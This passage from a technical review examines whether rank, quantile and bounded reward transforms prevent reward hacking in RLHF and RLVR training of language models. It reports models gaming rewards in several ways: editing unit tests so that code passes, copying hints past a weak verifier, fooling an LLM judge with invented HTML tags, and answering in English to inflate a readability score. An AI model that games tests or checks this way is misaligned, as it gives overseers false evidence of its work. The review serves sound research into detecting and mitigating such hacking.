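GOPO is the most direct test of ranking because it changes only one step of GRPO, replacing z-scores with evenly spaced ranks from +2 to −2. Choi and colleagues trained Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on summarization, chat and instruction following. The rewards came from Skywork and QRM, two open reward models that do well on a standard benchmark.

For summarization and chat, OpenAI's GPT-5 compared GOPO's responses with GRPO's on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. The response that won a majority of these five criteria won the comparison. The researchers randomized which response came first. This judge is more independent of the reward model than the one in the PPO experiments, although the complexity criterion may favour elaborate answers.

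The table shows GOPO's win rates over GRPO. The first two columns of figures compare the methods after the same amount of training, averaging the published results over three sampling temperatures, which control how random the responses are. The last column compares the final GRPO policy with an earlier GOPO policy that had the same proxy score on held-out prompts.

| Model and task | First three checkpoints | Last three checkpoints | Same proxy score |
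|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B, summarization | 54% | 56% | 52% |
| 1.7B, chat | 52% | 51% | – |
| 4B, summarization | 57% | 50% | 50% |
| 4B, chat | 51% | 54% | 52% |
| 8B, summarization | 57% | 57% | 52% |
| 8B, chat | 52% | 54% | 53% |

GOPO has a modest lead in most of these comparisons, but not all. At a temperature of 0.5, for example, its win rate was 46% near the end of the 4B summarization run and 47% at step 150 of the 8B chat run. Choi and colleagues' own figures therefore don't support their claim that GOPO's final policy is "guaranteed to either tie or win" whenever training stops.

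The last column is the most informative about hacking. If GRPO gained more of its proxy score from exploits than GOPO did, GOPO's responses should be clearly better when the proxy scores are equal. GOPO's win rate in these comparisons was only 50–53%. Its main advantage was speed. It reached GRPO's final proxy score in about half the steps, though its larger updates may account for some of that.

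Choi and colleagues used the KL divergence that the smallest model reached after 500 steps as a budget, and stopped training the larger models when GOPO reached it. This makes the runs comparable, but it doesn't extend them until quality declines. There may have been little reward hacking under either method by that point, so equal quality at equal proxy scores doesn't prove that ranking fails to prevent it.

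In the 4B summarization run, GOPO's proxy score stayed above GRPO's throughout training, on both training and held-out prompts, but its win rate against GRPO, as judged by GPT-5, fell from 57% to 50% by the last three checkpoints. GOPO may have begun to gain reward in ways that GPT-5 didn't value. GRPO may also have caught up in quality, or the change may be partly noise. The other five runs show no comparable drop.

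Win rates between two trained policies can't show whether either one deteriorated. GOPO's win rate against GRPO would stay the same if both deteriorated at the same rate, and it would rise if GRPO deteriorated faster, even as GOPO's own responses got worse. Comparing each checkpoint with the untrained model, or with an earlier checkpoint of the same run, would show which policy had changed.

The IFEval benchmark tests instruction following without using a language model to judge responses. Instead, a program checks whether each response obeys explicit constraints, such as a length limit or a ban on commas. With the 1.7B model, GOPO achieved higher scores than GRPO and reached them earlier in training. But Choi and colleagues compared the best checkpoint of each run, so their comparison leaves out any later decline. The scores also measure only whether responses meet the constraints, and a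 response can meet all of them and still be padded or wrong.

Choi and colleagues present example texts as signs that GOPO makes fewer unsupported claims. In one, a person who still drinks coffee asks about headaches on a low-calorie diet, and a GRPO summary wrongly states that the person avoids caffeine. The examples are suggestive at most, because Choi and colleagues selected them. Telling whether ranking made a difference would require a systematic count of factual errors.

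Unlike GOPO, the pairwise method that Wang, Li and colleagues proposed for image generation was a response to reward hacking they had observed. But the method changes the judge as well as how the reward is calculated, so the drop in distorted images could come from the new judge ordering images better rather than from the use of ranks. Isolating the effect of ranks would require a training run that ranked the original reward model's scores.

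## Training runs with bounded rewards that are not ranks

Ranking rewards both limits high scores and discards the spacing between scores, so we can't tell from runs with ranked rewards which effect matters. Researchers have also trained models on rewards that flatten high scores but keep much of the spacing below them. If those rewards prevent hacking, the protection may come from limiting high scores rather than from ranking.

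### The log-sigmoid reward

Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, call a response good if an annotator would prefer it to a chosen reference response. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the probability of this is σ(r − r_ref), where r_ref is the reference response's score. They want a policy that produces what the reference policy would produce, given that the response is good. Bayes' rule gets there by multiplying each response's probability by its chance of being good. Optimization under a KL penalty with β = 1 does the same if the reward is

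u(x, y) = log σ(r(x, y) − r_ref(x))

The slope of this reward is σ(r_ref − r), the probability that an annotator would prefer the reference response. Far below the reference, the slope is nearly 1, so the reward behaves like the raw score. The slope falls to 0.5 at the reference, 0.12 two points above it and below 0.01 five points above it. If one response beats the reference 99% of the time and another 99.9%, then at β = 1 the raw score multiplies the second's probability relative to the first's by about 10, and the log-sigmoid multiplies it by only 1.01. At β = 0.1, the factors are about 11 billion and 1.09.

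Wang and colleagues trained a small PaLM-2 model with PPO against reward models of 220 million parameters. For harmlessness, r_ref was the score of a stock refusal. For helpfulness, it was an estimate of the 85th percentile of the reference policy's scores on the prompt. That percentile only sets the zero point, and the reward still depends on how far the response's score is from it.

Repeating the training at many penalty strengths made it possible to compare policies at the same KL divergence. At every divergence, the log-sigmoid reward gave a higher win rate than the raw reward according to two judges. One was a larger reward model trained on the same preference data as the proxy, and the other was a PaLM-2 model given only instructions, so the second judge's agreement is more informative.

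Part of the gain probably comes from how training is spread across prompts, as with quantile rewards, because a reward that levels off leaves more of the KL divergence for prompts where the answers are still poor. At the same KL divergence, the policy trained on the log-sigmoid had fewer very high proxy scores and fewer very low ones.

Counts of known shortcuts are better evidence. Policies trained on raw helpfulness scores increasingly wrote their answers as lists, and those trained on raw harmlessness scores kept telling users to consult a doctor, therapist or lawyer. Both patterns were much less common with the log-sigmoid reward. The reward model still gave these answers higher scores, so limiting the reward for high scores seems to have reduced the use of these shortcuts without changing how the responses were ranked.

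Neither subtracting r_ref nor applying the log-sigmoid helped by itself. Subtracting r_ref does not change the optimum, because a constant added to every score on a prompt cancels. Applying the log-sigmoid alone made results worse, because zero has no fixed meaning on the raw scale.

### Adding helpfulness to harmlessness

The effect was larger when Wang and colleagues added the two rewards together. With raw scores, a response can make up for a bad score on one property with an extreme score on the other. Wang and colleagues compare a response that beats the reference 90% of the time on both properties with one that beats it 45% of the time on the first and 99% on the second. Their raw scores have the same sum, but with log-sigmoid rewards at β = 1, the balanced response gains 1.8 times as much probability as the other, because adding the logs multiplies the two chances of being good.

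The transform therefore changes the order of responses when rewards are summed, which it can't do with a single reward. This affects best-of-n selection, in which Wang and colleagues drew up to 191 candidates and picked the one with the highest combined reward. Responses picked by the transformed sum beat the reference policy's median on both properties more often than those picked by the raw sum. Wang and colleagues attribute that gain, and the gain from reinforcement learning at low divergence, to the better combination of rewards. At high divergence, the policy trained on raw sums deteriorated and the gap became much wider.

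Adding two quantile rewards would cap each property's contribution, but it wouldn't favour balance in the same way. A response at quantiles 1.0 and 0.4 would tie with one at 0.7 and 0.7. Adding the logarithms of the quantiles would favour the second.

### PAR as a softened quantile

Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, a paper they have since revised, drop the logarithm. Their reward, Preference as Reward (PAR), averages the sigmoid of the score difference over M reference responses:

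PAR(x, y) = (1/M) · Σ σ(r(x, y) − r(x, z_m)), with z_1, …, z_M drawn from π_ref

Under two proposed design principles, the reward should be bounded, and it should rise quickly at first and then level off. A sigmoid applied to the difference between the policy's and the reference policy's reward scores fits the second principle because training starts from the reference policy, so the differences start near zero, where the sigmoid is steepest.

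PAR is closely related to the quantile reward. If the difference inside its sigmoid is multiplied by a constant k, the sigmoid approaches a step function as k grows, giving 1 for a win, 0 for a loss and ½ for a tie. The average then approaches the quantile reward estimated from the same M samples. With k = 1, PAR resembles a quantile when scores on a prompt differ by many points, and keeps most of the spacing between scores when they differ by less than one point.

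The resemblance matters for rare exploits. The next table shows the exploits' share of the optimal policy's responses in the earlier invented case, where ordinary scores are uniform between 0 and 1 and one response in a million is an exploit that scores 3. The log-sigmoid's reference is the 85th percentile, and PAR and the quantile use a very large reference sample.

| Reward | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
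|---|---|---|
| Raw score | 99.98% | over 99.99% |
| Log-sigmoid | 0.08% | over 99.99% |
| PAR | 0.005% | over 99.99% |
| Quantile | 0.001% | 0.01% |

A smooth ceiling resists the exploit nearly as well as the quantile reward at β = 0.1, but it gives almost no protection at β = 0.01. Under PAR, the best ordinary response earns 0.62 and the exploit earns 0.92, a gap 30 times the smaller β. Under the quantile reward, the best ordinary responses earn almost as much as the exploit. In theory, then, ranking adds some protection beyond that of a ceiling when the penalty is weak.

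### Some bounded rewards collapse anyway

Fu and colleagues trained Gemma2-2B, an open Google model, with PPO on about 33,000 prompts. They compared PAR with the raw reward and seven other remedies. Three change the reward model. WARM averages the weights of several reward models, ODIN separates length from quality, and Reg adds a penalty during reward model training. The other four transform the scores. None of the seven is a rank or quantile reward.

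The table gives the results after one pass through the prompts, with DeepSeek-V3 as the judge. The win rate is measured against the untrained policy on AlpacaEval 2 and adjusted for length. MT-Bench is a second benchmark, scored out of 10.

| Reward | Limit on the reward | Win rate | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained policy | – | 50% | 4.6 |
| Raw score | None | 0.1% | 1.9 |
| Running z-score | None | 0.03% | 1.5 |
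| Clipped to one standard deviation around the running mean | Above and below, moving | 0% | 1.3 |
| Log-sigmoid | Above only | 48% | 4.8 |
| Scaled between running minimum and maximum | Above and below, moving | 67% | 4.9 |
| PAR | Above and below, fixed | 71% | 5.1 |

Besides padding, training on raw scores produced an incoherent string of technical and aerospace terms in response to a request for slides about chip design. Of the methods that changed the reward model, only WARM avoided a collapse, with a win rate of 61%.

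Clipping bounded the reward but still failed completely, probably because its limits follow the running mean. When the policy's scores rise, the ceiling rises too, and even higher scores earn more reward again. When Fu and colleagues instead capped the raw score at a constant such as 5, a lower cap reduced hacking. In-group ranks also have limits that move with the policy, so clipping's failure is weak evidence that they could fail too. But min–max scaling also has moving limits, and it did well over one pass.

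The methods that did best also shrink differences in reward, which makes the same KL penalty stronger relative to the reward. PAR's slope is never above ¼, so a given β is at least four times as strong as it would be with raw scores. Fu and colleagues used a weak penalty, β = 0.005, for the main comparison. In a separate test with raw rewards, raising β from 0.01 to 0.1 lowered the proxy score and improved the win rate. Part of PAR's advantage may therefore come from a stronger effective penalty. Comparing the methods at equal KL divergence, as the log-sigmoid experiments did, would have settled this.

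Over a second pass through the prompts, win rates fell with WARM and min–max scaling, PAR's nearest rivals, but stayed high and fairly steady with PAR. Fu and colleagues describe this as a delay in the onset of hacking, and concede that PAR does little to improve a run's best checkpoint. Its main benefit is that quality stays near its peak for longer, which makes it easier to choose when to stop. The levelling of the reward curve gives a practical signal for stopping.

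We would expect this if the order of the top responses is unreliable. The reward model ranked about 70% of test pairs correctly. Its predicted preference for the policy's response over the reference response tracked the judge's win rate up to about 0.8, which corresponds to a score gap of 1.4, but predicted it poorly above that. Limiting the reward at that point can delay the damage.

PAR worked about as well with one reference response as with ten. With one reference, it also did much better than a plain sigmoid of the raw score, which has the same bounds but doesn't compare the score with the reference policy. The tests included steeper sigmoids, with k = 2 and k = 3, which are closer to a quantile. Fu and colleagues say that how sharply the reward should level off is still an open question.

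### Hacking or a failing critic?

PPO uses a second network, the critic, to predict the reward a response will earn. Large or variable rewards are harder to predict, and bad predictions make updates erratic. Fu and colleagues give this as a main reason to bound the reward, and the critic's loss was lower and steadier with PAR.

The later runs covered four models trained on Anthropic's helpfulness data and compared PAR only with raw scores. Some of the failures look more like breakdown than hacking. With PPO on raw scores, Gemma2-9B's proxy score first rose without a gain in quality, then collapsed along with the win rate, which reached zero. A policy that exploits its reward model should keep a high proxy score. PAR prevented collapse on this model and on Llama 3.1 8B, but made little difference on Qwen3-4B.

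GRPO has no critic, which makes the effect of the reward easier to isolate. PAR made less difference with GRPO. On Gemma2-2B, training was stable with either reward. On Gemma2-9B, both led to mild hacking late in the run. On Llama, the win rate with raw scores fell from 68% to 52% as the proxy score kept rising. With PAR, the two also diverged, but the win rate ended at 62%. On Qwen, the final win rate was slightly higher with raw scores (84%) than with PAR (81%).

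GPT-5-nano judged these runs. Two of the paper's authors checked 200 of its comparisons for one PAR run and agreed with it about 75% of the time. They estimated the policy's win rate at 70% and 71.5%, close to GPT-5-nano's 68.5%. This supports the judge's reliability but can't confirm the difference between PAR and raw scores, since the sample contained no responses from raw-score training.

The Llama run is the most relevant to ranks because GRPO already caps z-scores within a group, so the sigmoid mainly changed the spacing between responses. This change reduced the decline but did not stop it.

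### When one reward dominates a sum

The scale of each reward also matters when several are added together. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, show that when GRPO normalizes a sum of uncorrelated rewards, each reward's correlation with the final advantage equals its standard deviation divided by that of the sum. With standard deviations of 1 and 5, the correlations are 0.20 and 0.98, so the first reward has almost no effect on training. Their method, also called MO-GRPO, converts each reward to a z-score before adding, which makes both correlations 0.71.

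The MO-GRPO experiments on translation used two rewards, one for accuracy and one for readability, and the readability reward varied more. Asked for easily readable Japanese, a Llama model trained with GRPO learned to answer in simple English, which the readability formula scored at 0.99. In translation into Chinese, 69% of its outputs were not in Chinese, compared with 15% before training and 6% with MO-GRPO. GPT-4o-mini preferred the GRPO translations to the untrained model's in 33% of comparisons, and the MO-GRPO translations in 72%.

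Ranking each reward separately should block the same route. Consider three invented translations:

| Translation | Accuracy | Readability | Raw sum | Sum of z-scores | Sum of ranks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful Japanese | 0.70 | 0.40 | 1.10 | +0.18 | 2 |
| Plainer Japanese | 0.65 | 0.50 | 1.15 | −0.24 | 2 |
| Simple English | 0.55 | 0.99 | 1.54 | +0.06 | 2 |

Here the lowest rank counts as 0 and the highest as 2. The English answer has the highest raw sum because readability has the wider range. Z-scores put the careful translation first, and ranks leave all three answers tied, so the English answer loses its lead under both. The scores have to be ranked before they are added, because ranking the raw sum would keep the English answer first.

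Ranks aren't necessary to prevent this hacking. It didn't appear either when Ichihara and colleagues scaled each reward with a fixed mean and standard deviation, and they conclude that a reasonable scale matters more than normalizing within each group. Correcting how the reward ordered outputs also worked. With a large readability penalty for non-Chinese output, plain GRPO produced such output only 1.2% of the time, and its win rate rose from 33% to 71.5%, about what MO-GRPO had reached without the penalty.

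Putting rewards on the same scale doesn't help if one is easier to earn. In *Multi-Reward Hacking*, Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) rewarded Qwen3-1.7B for solving mathematics problems and for using fewer than 200 tokens. Trained only on correctness, the model solved 48% of the problems in at least one of four attempts. Trained on both rewards with MO-GRPO, it solved 15%, and its answers shrank to an average of nine tokens and were usually bare guesses. Giving the two rewards equal weight favours guessing because a short answer always earns the brevity reward, while a serious attempt only sometimes earns the correctness reward. Ranking each reward separately and standardizing the ranks would have given the same advantages as MO-GRPO, because each reward had only two possible values. When the model received the brevity reward only for correct answers, it still solved 45% of the problems and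 its answers became a third shorter.

### GRPO, RLOO and DAPO under an exploitable reward

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, offer indirect evidence from models that answer questions about images. They built a reward with an obvious flaw. It gave +5 to one exact refusal phrase, +1 to other responses with "sorry" or "cannot", and −1 to everything else, with a deduction for long answers. They used three algorithms to train Qwen3-VL models with 2, 4 and 8 billion parameters. A much larger model judged which responses hacked the reward.

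The hacking rate with GRPO was 48–53% across model sizes. With RLOO, which compares each reward with the average of the others in the group but doesn't divide by the standard deviation, it was 67–68%. With DAPO, a variant of GRPO, it fell from 67% for the smallest model to 48.5% and 45.5% for the larger ones. Yao and colleagues attribute GRPO's lower rates to its normalization, which they say "dilutes extreme reward signals".

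The arithmetic only partly supports this. Suppose one of eight responses uses the winning phrase and the others earn −1. RLOO gives the winner an advantage of 6 and GRPO gives it 2.65, but GRPO shrinks the other seven advantages by the same factor, so the policy gets a smaller push in the same direction. If the best response is only a near miss at +1, GRPO still gives it 2.65, while RLOO gives it 2. Normalization therefore reduces the push towards the exploit once a response has found it, but increases the earlier push towards near misses.

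DAPO is a bigger problem for the explanation. In these runs it shared GRPO's settings except for the form of the loss and its clipping, so it presumably normalized rewards the same way. Yet the smallest model hacked as often with DAPO as with RLOO. Besides normalization, RLOO also differed from GRPO by including the KL penalty in the reward. We can't tell from these runs how much of the gap came from limiting extreme advantages. Even with GRPO, the most consistent of the three, about half of the responses still involved hacking.

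### Separating the ceiling from the ranking

These runs with bounded rewards make it likely that quantile rewards against a fixed reference would also delay hacking, since the two kinds of reward are so similar at moderate β. The runs are weaker evidence that in-group ranks would do so, because the limits of those ranks change as the policy changes. None of the runs measures the effect of discarding the spacing between scores.

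PAR suggests a way to refine the direct test of ranks against raw scores. Experimenters could keep the reward model, the prompts and the ten reference responses fixed and change only k, from PAR's sigmoid at k = 1 to the exact quantile reward. They would need to compare policies at equal KL divergence and use an algorithm without a critic, so that a steadier critic couldn't explain the result. If quality held up longer as k grew, ranking would add protection beyond that of bounding the reward. If quality fell instead, the spacing between scores must have carried useful information.

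A planted exploit, such as a rare phrase that the reward model scores several points too high, would make the test sharper. For such a phrase, the calculation above predicts a small difference between PAR and the quantile reward at β = 0.1 and a very large one at β = 0.01, if training samples the phrase often enough for the policy to learn it.

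## Training runs where the exploit already earns the top score

A bounded reward can still put an exploit well above ordinary responses, but under a pass-or-fail reward, an exploit can at best tie with a correct answer. Pass-or-fail rewards are common in mathematics and coding, where a program called a verifier scores each response 1 or 0. An exploit is then a wrong response that the verifier accepts. No score is extreme, so if this kind of training leads to hacking, extreme scores can't be the cause.

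### What ranking does to a pass or a fail

Replacing a pass-or-fail reward with in-group ranks makes no difference after standardization if tied responses share a rank. If the software breaks ties arbitrarily, some passes randomly earn more than others, which only adds noise.

For the quantile reward, suppose a share s of the reference policy's responses pass. When ties count half, a pass earns 1 − s/2 and a fail earns (1 − s)/2. The gap is always ½, so the optimal policy is the same as under the original reward with twice the β. When ties count in full, as in QRPO, a pass earns 1 and a fail earns 1 − s, so the gap is s. On a hard prompt where 5% of reference responses pass, this has the same effect as keeping the original reward and multiplying β by 20. The transform can weaken training, but it never rewards a correct answer more than an exploit.

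When correct answers and exploits earn the same reward, the exact optimum under a KL penalty leaves their relative proportions unchanged. *Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) therefore compares this optimum to a filter that removes only rejected responses, which would make both correct answers and exploits more common. Actual training can differ greatly from this optimum.

### A verifier that checks two digits out of twelve

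In *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards), Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) built a task with a deliberately weak verifier. Each prompt gives six digits, all 1s and 2s, and a rule for replacing each digit with a pair. If 1 becomes 21 and 2 becomes 12, for example, then 112122 becomes 212112211212. A response is correct only if all twelve digits are right, but the verifier checks only the last two. The prompt also contains a hint with the right last pair and a wrong beginning, so a model can pass by copying the hint.

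The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2-0.5B, a small open model, on a mixture of 30% correct solutions, 30% copied hints and 40% answers that the verifier rejects. A second mixture used 40%, 40% and 20%. They then ran GRPO for 20 rounds with two prompts per round, eight responses per prompt and no KL penalty. They used five random seeds for each mixture. The table gives average results on test prompts. The hacked share is the share of accepted responses that are exploits.

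| Fine-tuning mixture | Stage | Accepted | Correct | Hacked share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30/30/40 | Before GRPO | 69.5% | 30.5% | 56.2% |
| 30/30/40 | After GRPO | 99.4% | 2.2% | 97.8% |
| 40/40/20 | Before GRPO | 80.5% | 31.2% | 61.2% |
| 40/40/20 | After GRPO | 98.8% | 0.5% | 99.5% |

With the first mixture, all five seeds showed the same three changes. Correctness fell almost to zero, whereas it would have risen to roughly 44% as acceptance approached 100% if training had acted as a filter, assuming all prompts were alike. The rewards contained no outlier for a rank transform to remove.

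The experiment is small, with only 320 training responses per run, and the seeds for a mixture all began from the same fine-tuned model. Its starting point is also extreme, because the researchers had taught the model the exploit, which made up more than half of accepted responses when the runs began. This starting share probably matters a good deal. In simulations with simpler policies, Moya and colleagues found that correctness fell throughout training when exploits began as 50% of accepted responses. At 30% it rose and then fell, and at 10% it rose throughout.

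### Why the likelier response wins a tie

GRPO gives tied responses the same advantage, but it reinforces the more common kind of response more often. Suppose a group of eight contains four exploits, two correct answers and two rejected answers. Each exploit and each correct answer gets an advantage of 0.58, so the exploits get 2.31 in total and the correct answers get 1.15. *When Correct Solutions Repeat* (2026) describes the same effect among correct solutions, where the more common forms get more of the credit.

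The exact optimum would add equal amounts to the log-probabilities of exploits and correct answers. Gradient training adds more to whichever is already likelier. Moya and colleagues illustrate this with a policy that has just three possible responses, one of each kind, and a separate adjustable parameter for each. The logarithm of the ratio of exploits to correct answers then changes at the rate

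(1 − p) · (p_H − p_G)

where p_H is the probability of the exploit, p_G that of the correct answer, and p their sum. If the exploit starts ahead, its lead grows until the verifier accepts nearly everything and the updates fade.

This effect alone seems too weak to explain the digit experiment. Solving the equation from the first mixture's starting point, with 39.1% exploits and 30.5% correct answers, gives a hacked share of about 72% when acceptance reaches 99.4% (a calculation not in the paper), whereas the observed share was 97.8%. A real network has no separate parameter for each response, so an update that favours one response also changes the others.

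The paper's general condition allows for this. Let s_G, s_H and s_N be the average directions in which the network's parameters must move to make correct answers, exploits and rejected answers more likely. With q for the hacked share, q grows exactly when

(s_H − s_G) · (s_G − s_N) + q · ‖s_H − s_G‖² > 0

The second term is the advantage that exploits get from being common, and it is never negative. The first term is positive if an update that favours correct answers over rejected ones also favours exploits over correct answers. In the digit task, an update that makes the last pair more accurate might encourage copying even more than full solutions, because the hint contains the right last pair. If the first term is negative enough, the hacked share falls. The condition holds for infinitely small, exact gradient steps with no KL penalty, which real training only approximates.

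An exploit also has an advantage if it works on many prompts. Li and colleagues, who proposed the filter comparison, trained a tiny transformer on 64 single-digit multiplication problems. For each problem, the verifier accepted the right answer and one wrong answer. When every problem had a different accepted wrong answer, the hacked share fell from about 13% to 2.5%. When all 64 had the same one, the hacked share ended at 16% on average, though the ten seeds ranged from 2% to 56%. With a learning rate three times as high, it rose in all ten seeds, by 60 percentage points on average.

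The network uses the same parameters for every problem, so when the grader accepts a wrong answer on one problem, that answer becomes more likely on all of them, and when the grader rejects it on another, it becomes less likely. Ties therefore favour responses that the policy already gives often and that earn the reward on many prompts. These need not be exploits, but padding or a copied hint fits this description better than a hard solution does.

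Breaking ties in favor of rarer responses is a risky remedy. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) finds that GRPO seldom reinforces correct answers that the policy rarely gives, and attributes this to the optimizer rather than the objective. Its method ranks the responses in a group by probability and cuts the reward of likelier accepted ones by up to about a quarter. That would help a rare correct answer compete with a common exploit, but it would give a rare exploit the same help against common correct answers.

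### Labels that break the tie

Correctness in the digit experiment improved once training used correctness labels. Moya and colleagues audited accepted responses and added a correction that made the audited exploits less likely. Final correctness on the first mixture was 97.2% when they audited every accepted response (an average of 293 per run) and 95.2% when they audited a quarter of them (72 per run).

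The training record alone can't show that copying hints was an exploit, because the responses, rewards and updates would have been identical if copied hints had counted as correct. Any ranking of the verifier's scores uses only that record, so it can't tell the two cases apart either.

### Altering the tests

Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, found that models began hacking without demonstrations. They trained Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B with GRPO on medium and hard LeetCode problems. A program earned 0.5 points for compiling and 3 more for passing every test. The models could edit the tests, though no prompt told them to. A response with altered tests could therefore earn 3.5 points, the same as an honest solution.

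Early attempts to alter the tests mostly failed, and the models shifted to honest solving for a while. Few honest solutions passed, and after about 25 steps successful tampering took over. On easier problems, Phi kept solving honestly, but Llama, which solved fewer of them, still turned to tampering. Wu and Tang limited how many correct responses could contribute to each update. Lower limits brought the tampering on sooner, as we would expect if honest solutions and successful tampering earn the same reward and compete for credit.

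Ranks would have made little difference here. Suppose one response in a group of 16, the size used in these runs, passes by altering the tests and the other 15 only compile. The response that passes has a z-score of 3.87 whether the scores are standardized directly or converted to ranks first.

The next table shows how often the trained models altered tests when they had the chance, and how many test problems they solved when they didn't.

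| Training | Phi: altered tests | Phi: solved | Llama: altered tests | Llama: solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Editable tests, no remedy | 99.9% | 1.2% | 78.9% | 1.9% |
| Shortcut signal suppressed while generating | 72.3% | 6.1% | 53.4% | 3.0% |
| Penalty from a language-model judge | 31.6% | 8.1% | 23.6% | 4.3% |
| Reward discounted by shortcut signal | 24.9% | 12.0% | 15.1% | 5.1% |
| Tests not editable | 2.5% | 15.2% | 1.9% | 6.8% |

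Wu and Tang derived the shortcut signal from the model's internal activations. They compared activations on pairs of sentences that did or didn't describe taking an illegitimate shortcut, and used the average difference as a direction for scoring responses. The most effective remedy lowered the reward of responses that scored high in this direction before GRPO normalized the group. It also worked on two Qwen3 models, cutting tampering from 79% to 18% in one and from 75% to 16% in the other. Like the judge's penalty, it gives different rewards to responses that the tests score equally. Wu and Tang acknowledge that restricting access to the tests is usually simpler.

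### Fooling a judge that scores from 1 to 5

A language-model judge is closer to a reward model than a set of tests is. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5 models on GSM8K, with another 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model as the judge. The judge received the correct answer and scored each response for correctness from 1 to 5. An exploit could earn a 5, the same top score as a correct answer.

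Without regularization, training against the judge cut the 1.5-billion-parameter policy's accuracy from 37.5% to 1.9%. Some responses fooled the judge with excessive brackets and invented HTML tags. With a KL penalty, training against the judge reached 55.5% accuracy. Replacing the judge with an exact check of the final answer gave 72.9%.

Gradient regularization did best, at 67.8%. It penalizes large gradients, which steers training away from policies whose reward changes sharply when the parameters change slightly. The methods ranked in the same order for a policy with 0.5 billion parameters, which reached 20.7% with no regularization, 24.2% with the KL penalty and 41.0% with gradient regularization. However, this policy never fell below its starting accuracy of 3%. Ackermann and colleagues report repeated runs only for this smaller policy.

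Unlike an audit, gradient regularization uses no information about which responses are wrong. It works if exploits are the more fragile way to earn reward, and the researchers concede that it could favour an exploit that isn't fragile. In simulations by Moya and colleagues, exploits became more common under the same kind of penalty.

Converting the judge's scores to ranks would change the spacing between a 2 and a 5, which might slow the early spread of an exploit. Once the policy regularly produces responses that wrongly earn a 5, those responses share the top rank with correct answers.

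### Do graded scores avoid the tie?

Learned reward models give finely graded scores, so an exploit may score below the best honest answer. This is a fair objection to drawing conclusions from pass-or-fail rewards. If an honest answer scores 3.02 and a padded one 3.00, in-group ranks put the honest answer a full step ahead. Sampled quantiles can turn this difference into a tie, because both answers earn exactly 1 if they beat all K reference samples.

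Graded rewards can also produce ties at the top score. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to explain why an access-control policy had allowed or blocked a request. Because a program could compute exactly which features of the request settled the decision, every explanation had a true score. One of the proxies measured only the extent to which the cited features were enough to settle the decision. An explanation that cites only the decisive features gets the top score, but so does one that cites every feature, which takes no understanding of the policy.

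After 150 steps of training on this proxy, the proxy score was 0.94, but the true score had fallen from 0.73 to 0.67 and the explanations cited more features than before. Training on the true score instead raised the true score to 0.87. Another flawed proxy did no harm. It didn't distinguish between certain related features but otherwise ranked explanations well, and training on it gave true scores of 0.81 and 0.84 in two runs.

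Arunkumar and colleagues predicted the difference by measuring selection error before training. Selection error is the probability that the proxy scores the worse of two explanations higher when their true scores differ, with ties counting half. It was 21% for the first proxy and 3% for the second. The amount of damage varied a lot when they repeated the experiment in other setups, but the first proxy did some damage in all ten runs.

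Selection error over all pairs would give too little information about the top of a learned reward model's ranking. To check the top, someone would have to score many responses to each prompt, read the highest-scoring ones, and count how often an exploit ties with or beats the best honest answer. If they find no exploit among the top 100 of 10,000 reference responses to a prompt, then exploits that score in the top 1% make up less than 0.03% of the reference policy's responses, with 95% confidence. By the exploit-share formula, these exploits would make up at most about 0.3% of the optimal policy's responses at β = 0.1, and 3% at β = 0.01.

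Researchers would have to repeat the count during training, because the policy starts to produce responses that the reference policy almost never gives. They should also record how common each exploit is and how many prompts it works on, since these determine which response wins a tie. None of the experiments with quantile or rank rewards described earlier reports such a count.
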